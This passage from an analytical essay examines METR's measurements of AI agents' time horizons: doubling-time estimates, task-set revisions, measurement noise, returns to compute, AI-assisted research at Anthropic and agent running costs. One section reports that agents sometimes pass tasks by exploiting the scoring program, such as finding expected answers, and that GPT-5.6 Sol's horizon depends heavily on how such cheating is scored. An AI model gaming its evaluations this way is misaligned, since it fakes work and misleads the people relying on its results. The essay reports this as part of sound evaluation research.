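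The slope is 0.207 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 4.8 months and the horizon grows by a factor of 5.6 a year. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a doubling time of 7 months gives a factor of 3.3, while one of 3.5 months gives almost 11.

METR fits its line only to models that were state of the art when they came out. Otherwise the release of a small, cheap model would make progress appear to slow. But choosing the models with the longest measured horizons also favours those whose measurements came out too high by luck. Recent horizons are the noisiest, so this selection probably makes growth look slightly faster than it is.

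The line also depends on which models METR tests and when companies release them. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If the true doubling time were seven months and companies started releasing models two months after training them instead of six, the horizons on the chart would rise by about half a doubling without any change in the pace of research.

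### The estimates

When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for both task sets from three starting dates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a newer doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, but the figure is second-hand, from the technology news site The Information.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
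|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, as first published | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| TH1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| TH1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| TH1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
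| November 2026 update, from Faisal | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals. METR gave none for the periods since 2024, although those estimates are based on the shortest stretch of data.

METR's main estimate in the original chart was a doubling every seven months, though it thought a faster rate of four months might have begun in 2024. In their reports on the November update, Faisal and Newsroom America both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. This can mislead anyone comparing the figures, because 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend of seven months but barely faster than the four-month rate.

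The LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports yearly growth of about threefold before 2024 and tenfold since, which correspond to doubling times of about 230 and 110 days. METR's own TH1.1 figure since 2024 is higher, at 17-fold a year. Anyone quoting a yearly factor should therefore say which task set and starting date it comes from.

### One line or two

The estimated doubling time falls each time the starting date moves forward, on both task sets. If horizons had always grown at the same rate, a later starting date would make the estimate noisier but wouldn't consistently change it. In the worked example, the doubling time between neighbouring models also falls, from 6.3 months to 3.7 and then to 3. The first and last models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, lie above the fitted line, and the middle two, o1 and GPT-5, lie below it, as they would if the points followed a curve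 that bends upwards.

A researcher can test for such a bend by comparing the fit of one straight line with that of two lines that meet at a break date. The two lines will always fit at least as well, because they have an extra slope and a date to adjust. They are evidence of a bend only if they improve the fit by more than noise alone would be likely to.

Measurement noise affects the estimated doubling time more when the models span a shorter period. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months, and an evaluator measures eight models with a typical error of a factor of 1.5, about the error for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1. If the models are spread evenly over six years, 95% of her estimates will be between 6.2 and 8 months. If they are spread evenly over two years, the range widens to 5.1–11 months.

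Even the wider range doesn't reach METR's 89 days, so independent errors of this size probably don't explain the whole speed-up. However, METR's errors aren't independent, because it tests every model on the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to suit recent models, all the recent horizons will be too long. METR accounts for this in its intervals by resampling the tasks, but it doesn't account for chance in which models companies released.

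A researcher who tries many break dates and reports the one with the sharpest bend will often find a break even when the underlying trend has none. Evidence for a break is stronger if the researcher has a reason outside the data for choosing the date. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is a better reason than the start of a calendar year.

A trend measured from 2024 also starts from a low point. On TH1.1, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, reached only about 5 minutes, compared with about 16 at the long-run rate. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which is six doublings from GPT-4o, or one every 93 days. If GPT-4o had been on the long-run trend, reaching 320 minutes would have taken only 4.3 doublings, or one every 130 days. Catching up after a slow year therefore explains a good part of the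 apparent speed-up since 2024, but not all of it.

A speed-up could still mean either that the pace rose once and then stayed at the new level, or that doubling times keep shrinking. METR tested one curve with shrinking doubling times, a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. An exponential fitted much better than the hyperbola or linear growth in task length. But this comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it can't rule out a change in the trend that became visible later.

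METR also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits a one-time speed-up better than continuing acceleration. It is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. If doubling times had kept shrinking through 2026, the later estimate should be shorter, unless it covers a longer period.

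### New tasks and the March 2026 correction

Revising the tasks raised the estimated growth rate since 2023, even though the models stayed the same. TH1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend line became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose.

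| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First version of GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Average doubling time | 172 days | 151 days |

The evidence for a break also depends on the tasks used, as these two models show. At the long-run rate, the horizon would have doubled about five times between their releases, multiplying it by 32. This predicts a horizon of 173 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, which is within its confidence interval of 110 to 1,268, but 112 minutes on TH1.1, which is below the interval of 170 to 729.

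But GPT-4's horizon is uncertain too. If it were 6.9 minutes, the top of its TH1.1 interval, the prediction would be 221 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 would fit the old rate again. The results on the new tasks make a constant growth rate less plausible but don't rule it out.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 the better set overall. That is probably true for measuring current models, since TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. But that doesn't establish which set gives the right growth rate, because there is no standard list of tasks that both sets are meant to sample.

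The six-year estimate barely changed and was 196 days with both the old and newer measurements. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both calculations. These early points help determine the slope, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR also found that a straight line fit slightly less well with the newer measurements, as it would if growth had sped up.

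At the same time, METR switched to different software for running the agents. It compared the old and new software on five models, using the old tasks. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, possibly because its prompts suited them. On the new tasks, though, the old and new software gave nearly the same horizons for the three models METR tried. The tasks and ordinary variation between runs therefore explain most of the change.

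METR published all these estimates before March 2026, when it corrected its success curves and lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the correction had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the oldest models' horizons unchanged, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 138 days instead of 131, and the doubling time since 2024 would be about 94 days instead of 89. The correction therefore removes only a small part of the speed-up. Errors in the human times could matter more if they change with task length.

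### Evidence from other measures

If AI progress sped up in 2024, other tests should show it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI offers two reasons for the exception: models taking WeirdML V2 can't use external tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that setup. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go undetected.

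The three positive results make it less likely that the speed-up is an artifact of METR's tasks, but they don't show that it extends to work in general. Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. METR's tasks are also easy to check this way. If developers got much better at training models on checkable tasks, all these measures would rise faster, even if progress on other work continued at the old pace.

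METR has also estimated horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. These results support exponential growth more than a break in the trend, though METR cautions that many of these data are less robust than its own measurements.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is some evidence of a later speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible for the company's overall pace.

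The result is open to the same questions as METR's chart. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The result also depends heavily on the most recent models. According to Infobae, Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company hadn't yet released.

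If horizon growth had sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would have fallen from 89 days to about 47. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which shows no such speed-up. Both results could still be right, because Anthropic's index covers one company, measures progress on a different scale, and includes models that METR couldn't put on a public chart.

### Measurement at the top of the scale

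The newest models most affect whether the trend line seems to bend, but METR's estimates for them are the least reliable. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes and longer ones that it fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has 31 longer tasks, but a strong model passes many of them.

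A few results can then move the horizon a long way. Suppose an evaluator has 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and success falls with task length at a slope (β) of 0.6:

| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 of 31 | 18 hours |
| 19 of 31 | 34 hours |
| 22 of 31 | 71 hours |

Six more passes quadruple the horizon. Among models that double every four months, that would look like eight months of progress.

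Adding long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise, but newer models soon need even longer tasks. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1.0, and 2.3 times on TH1.1, after METR added more long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had on TH1.0.

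This uncertainty affects estimates of recent growth much more than estimates of long-run growth. In the worked example, raising Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 5 hours to 66 shortens the doubling time of the whole trend line from 5.5 months to 3.9, but it shortens the doubling time between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 8 months to 1.3. Someone who looked only at those two models could conclude either that progress had slowed or that it had sped up sharply.

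Lee observes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that this helped create an impression of acceleration. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration in those few months was real or a statistical artefact. He is right about a two-month gap, but the evidence for faster growth since 2023 is stronger because it uses more models, many of which METR measured well below the ceiling.

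Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, for example by finding the expected answers instead of doing the work. METR checks its runs for cheating, automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before the scores are final. If a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

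GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, is an extreme case. Its horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. Measured from GPT-5's 3-hour horizon about ten months earlier, those values imply doubling times of about 5.3, 2.2 and 1.5 months. The difference comes from a decision about what counts as success, so running the model more times wouldn't resolve it.

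Counting cheated runs as failures best describes what the agent delivered, because faked work is useless to a client. But it can understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out cheated runs avoids guessing about this, but it removes evidence from some tasks and not others. Counting them as passes makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know how well the agent can satisfy a scoring program.

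### What TH2 repairs

Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding task design. The total would be higher because METR uses only successful attempts, and people often fail tasks of this length.

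TH2's tasks are much longer, so strong models again face tasks they are likely to fail, which fixes the most basic problem at the top of the scale. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

That report fits the faster trend. An increase from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. But if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the doubling time was 2.3 months. Longer tasks can improve this estimate only if METR also tests the older model on them.

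The true lengths of TH2's tasks are still uncertain. METR already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and timing people on week-long work is even harder. If the estimates for the longest TH2 tasks were twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's real horizon would be about 20 hours, and the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6 would be 9.5 months instead of four.

Combining results from two task sets can also make growth appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% without any change in the model. If a similar shift affected only the models measured on TH2, it would add about 0.6 of a doubling. That would make little difference over the nine or so doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but it would be more than a third of the growth between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The best check is to test several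 models on both sets, as METR did with 14 models in January.

Even with the new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues still report imprecise estimates for the strongest models. TH2 also includes more open-ended work, which is harder to score because a horizon requires each attempt to count as a pass or a fail. That is straightforward for a program with a complete set of tests. But two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the result of a week-long research project is good enough, and the horizon would then depend on who scored it.

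## Dividing the growth by training compute

To judge whether returns to compute are accelerating, we have to compare the growth in horizons with the growth in compute over the same period.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At the fivefold rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. If horizons double every seven months, they double about 2.5 times in that period, so a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a horizon 5.5 times as long. If they double every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reports from METR's November 2026 update, they double 4.8 times, and the same increase in compute goes with a horizon 27 times as long.

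For other growth rates, the calculation is:

*m* = 12 / log₁₀ *c*

horizon growth per OOM = 2^(*m*/*D*)

Here *c* is the factor by which compute grows each year, *m* is the number of months it takes to grow tenfold, and *D* is the doubling time in months.

If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes only about ten months to grow tenfold. Horizons have less time to double, so the factors are smaller:

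| Doubling time | Horizon growth per OOM of training compute | Horizon growth per OOM of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 3.6 months | 27 | 7.1 |

Both columns show a higher return in the faster period, but two periods are too few to show whether the return keeps rising. The higher factors also depend on assuming that compute and efficiency grew at the same pace in both periods.

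### How much the answer depends on the compute figures

The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish how much compute they used for training. Outsiders therefore have to assume a growth rate, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Factor per OOM, 7-month doubling | Factor per OOM, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 127 |
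| 4 times | 7.2 | 46 |
| 5 times | 5.5 | 27 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 10 |
| 23 times | 2.4 | 5.5 |

If training compute grew fivefold a year during the slower period and 23-fold a year during the faster one, the return stayed at 5.5, and task length grew faster only because developers scaled compute faster. The return also depends on the estimated doubling time. With compute growing fivefold a year, METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days gives a return of 58, twice the return from a doubling time of 3.6 months.

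Figures for the whole industry are only a rough guide to how fast one developer's training compute grows. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that raw computing capacity for AI in the United States more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but that total includes the computers that run models for customers. A developer could increase its largest training run much faster than this by moving computers from other work, or more slowly if it needed them to serve customers.

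Algorithmic efficiency is harder still to estimate. Whitfill and colleagues put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that range gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Factor per OOM of effective compute, 7-month doubling | Factor per OOM of effective compute, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 10 |
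| 3 times | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 3.5 times | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 37 times | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The return on effective compute would have stayed at 2.7 if the yearly gain in efficiency had jumped from threefold to nearly 40-fold. A gain that large would be extraordinary if it came from the usual improvements to pretraining. But a new training method also counts as a gain in efficiency if it reaches the same horizon with less compute, so a large gain over a year or two isn't impossible.

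### Measuring the return directly

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated the return by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, instead of dividing one growth rate by another. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their horizons should come mainly from compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

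They found that the horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplied it by 2.8. This is close to the 2.7 calculated from the seven-month trend, assuming efficiency triples every year. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single power law explained 91% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

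The horizons of the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, which isn't the best use of compute for the largest ones. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. A more flexible curve with diminishing returns explained 97%, which is only weak evidence that returns diminish, but the experiment gives no sign that returns to compute accelerate. It can't show whether the return has changed since, because both model families date from 2024, before developers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning.

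Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5-fold estimate of efficiency from the growth in METR's horizons. They used the power of 0.454 to work out how much effective compute must have grown, then removed the part that came from training compute. Because this method assumes a constant return, putting the estimate back into the calculation can't test whether the return was constant. They report that their estimate closely matches an earlier one by Ho and colleagues, who didn't use time horizons.

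The return is higher if we count all the compute a company uses for research and development, because some of it is used for experiments that produce better algorithms. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's horizons and its total R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in R&D compute came with a horizon about ten times as long. This figure is the more useful one for an investor considering a larger research budget, while the 2.8 is more useful for someone planning a single larger training run with existing methods.

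### A one-time shift into reinforcement learning

The LessWrong essay that estimates horizon growth at tenfold a year attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand with little extra compute while it was still a small share of the training total. If so, the higher return on compute is temporary, because that share rises as developers expand reinforcement learning.

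Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning triples the horizon:

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in total | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | | 1 hour |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 3 hours |
| 100 | 200 | 82% | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | 27 hours |

The first two increases lengthen the horizon ninefold while total compute only doubles. At that rate, a full OOM of total compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1,600, which couldn't last. The third increase lengthens it by a factor of 4.4 per OOM. The return on reinforcement learning is constant in this example, but the return on total compute looks enormous until reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the total.

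By the essay's calculation, if horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as the old trend predicts. That equals about two extra years of progress at the old pace, without a faster rise in compute costs. The author expects growth to slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027, but accepts that progress could speed up instead.

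So far, there is little sign of the slowdown. By Naam's reading of METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.6, although one commenter on the essay thought the 80% horizons had already returned to the earlier slope after o3. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months also suggests continued fast growth, but if METR calculated it from several years of models, a slowdown in the last few months would barely show.

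The timing of the speed-up is consistent with this explanation and with others. Reasoning models used both more reinforcement learning and more computation at run time than earlier models, and a chart of horizons against release dates can't show how much each contributed.

### Faster growth in other inputs

Developers also use compute for experiments, hire researchers and buy data. If these inputs grew faster, algorithms could improve faster even if the compute in each training run grew at its usual pace.

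*The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. The essay adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't lengthen the longest horizon any company has achieved.

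*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the first three months of 2026 at an annualised factor of 81, so the company certainly had more money to spend. But revenue can rise much faster than compute, since a company has to wait for chips and data centres.

The model that Whitfill and colleagues use lets us check how much faster the inputs would have to grow. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and the horizon grows at this rate:

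*g*(horizon) = 0.454 × (*g*(training compute) + 0.95 × *g*(experiment compute))

Each *g* is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude. The 0.95 sets how strongly algorithms respond to research inputs and comes from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a seven-month doubling time requires experiment compute to grow about threefold a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires about 39-fold growth.

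Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of growth in all AI computing is far below 39-fold a year. One company could increase its experiment compute faster than the industry adds capacity, but probably not that fast for several years. Faster growth in experiment compute therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole speed-up on METR's chart, unless experiments have become much more productive than the model assumes. It could still explain a large part of a smaller acceleration, such as the one METR found at Anthropic.

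### AI speeding up AI research

If AI agents do part of AI research, better agents could produce better algorithms, which would produce better agents. This is the only one of the three explanations in which progress speeds up further progress, so it makes continuing acceleration more plausible than the others do.

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR worked on the study. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

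METR's main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This result is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae also reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

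METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, and if the 1.9 is right, Anthropic got more progress from each OOM of *training* compute, though not necessarily from each OOM of *effective* compute. As a rule of thumb, *The Real World vs the Graphs* equates five points on the original index with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, doublings per OOM of training compute would also have risen 1.9-fold.

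METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already doubling faster than every seven months. The study therefore describes a possible second acceleration and can't explain the one that began around 2024. Applying its result to the seven-month trend would raise the factor per OOM from 5.5 to 25, which is almost the same as the 27 from the 3.6-month trend, but the match is misleading because the study used a different baseline.

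### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers this substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, so without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The AI contribution probably grew during the year, since METR thinks other causes also mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. The essay suggests a larger training run was another likely factor.

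Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and making each researcher faster doesn't speed up the company by the same factor if everyone has to wait for experiments.

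Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds an objection on that last point. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the amount of research labour but compute stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

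His objection is compatible with METR's finding about *training* compute, because R&D compute includes the experiments that precede a large training run. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more R&D compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of that growth. But a regulator would still want to know the two shares separately, since Tadepalli's result implies that limiting R&D compute would slow progress considerably.

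The distinction also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the increase came from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is harder to judge than METR's 80% suggests.

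Outsiders can't settle this from the published report. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That may be a good reason to keep the details private, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument.

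### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues developed their model to forecast how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. If the horizon is a power of effective compute and experiments drive better algorithms, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute. Suppose R&D compute grows fivefold a year and horizons double every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, the doubling time rises to 14 months.

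Compute growth could slow because larger investments take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these delays:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
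| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

At fivefold growth a year, a developer needs ten times as much compute every 17 months. If new capacity takes four or five years to build, the developer has to commit the money about three orders of magnitude of compute growth in advance, before it knows whether the intervening models will earn enough to pay for that capacity.

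Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that agents will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend would imply. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

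If returns to compute diminish, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggest, the delays get longer. For example, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

These dates already look too late, at least for the shorter milestones. At the seven-month pace, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have reached a 40-hour week around January 2028. Faisal reports that agents could already finish such tasks in 2026, so the forecasts started from a pace that was too slow. This doesn't refute the link between horizons and compute, because the projected slowdown hasn't begun.

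The link would also be weaker if AI did more of the research. The main model assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI made effective research labour grow tenfold a year, the same formula would give a reduction of only about 30%.

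### Observations that would separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when one input stops growing unusually fast:

| Main cause of the speed-up | Reinforcement learning reaches a stable share of compute | Experiment compute and staff return to their old growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Shift into reinforcement learning | Horizon growth slows | Little change |
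| Faster growth in other inputs | Little change | Horizon growth slows |
| AI speeding up research | Little change | Horizon growth slows somewhat but stays above the old trend |

The doubling time after both changes would therefore be the most useful observation. If it stays well below seven months, and training compute isn't growing faster than before, AI's contribution to research becomes the most likely explanation. If it returns to seven months, AI assistance has probably not changed the long-run pace much.

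Waiting for both changes could take years, and outsiders might not notice when they happen. A developer could answer the question sooner by publishing how much compute each major model used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, even if only as ratios to the previous model. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures in many of these areas, so an independent evaluator could publish such ratios if the company agreed.

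None of this would show whether the return on effective compute has changed. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the Llama and Qwen comparison with current methods, training several sizes of model with the same recipe and measuring their horizons. If tenfold compute still multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, newer algorithms have raised horizons at every level of compute without changing the return. If the factor is higher but the same across model sizes, the new methods scale better. Returns accelerate only if the factor rises from the smaller models to the larger ones, and detecting a rise would require models spanning at least two orders of magnitude in training compute.

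## Counting the cost of running the agent

Training a model is a one-time cost for the developer, but clients pay for computation every time an agent attempts a task. Longer reasoning, more tool calls, voting and retries all raise the cost per task. Part of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from spending more on each task, rather than from better models that can complete longer tasks without the extra spending.

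Suppose a new agent has an 8-hour horizon and its predecessor had a 2-hour one. On its predecessor's budget, the new agent reaches only 4 hours, and it needs ten times as much money to reach 8. One of the two doublings comes from the better model and the other from the extra spending, but a chart of horizons against release dates shows only the total increase.

### The cost of one success

If a client can recognise failures and reruns the agent until it succeeds, she needs 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. So:

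expected cost of one success = cost per attempt / *p*

Suppose an attempt costs *c* dollars for each hour the task would take a person. With a constant hazard rate and a half-life of *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), which gives:

expected cost of one success = *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

A person's cost grows only in proportion to *t*. The agent's cost has an extra factor that doubles with each additional half-life. Here is an agent that costs $10 per human hour and has a half-life of four hours, compared with an engineer who costs $120 an hour:

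| Task length | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of one success | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (half the half-life) | $20 | 71% | $28 | $240 |
| 4 hours (one half-life) | $40 | 50% | $80 | $480 |
| 8 hours (two) | $80 | 25% | $320 | $960 |
| 16 hours (four) | $160 | 6% | $2,560 | $1,920 |

The agent and the engineer cost the same on tasks of about 14 hours. If the agent's price fell by 90%, that length would rise to about 28 hours. Halving the agent's error rate, which doubles its half-life, would raise it slightly more than the price cut would.

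The client can reduce the waste. If she could detect each mistake as it happened and restart immediately, a success on the 16-hour task would cost about $870. Dividing the task into four parts and checking each one would reduce that to $320. But if the engineer needs an hour to check each attempt at the whole task, and a success takes 16 attempts on average, the checking alone costs $1,920, as much as having her do the task herself.

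### When success falls more slowly

If the agent's success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate implies, long tasks become much cheaper. The next table keeps the same prices and 50% horizon but uses a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with β at 0.6:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $28 | $32 | $33 |
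| 4 hours | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 8 hours | $320 | $229 | $201 |
| 16 hours | $2,560 | $787 | $528 |

The agent now costs the same as the engineer for tasks of about 34 hours on the Weibull curve and 218 hours on the log-logistic. These lengths differ so much because they depend on the far end of each curve, where there are few measurements.

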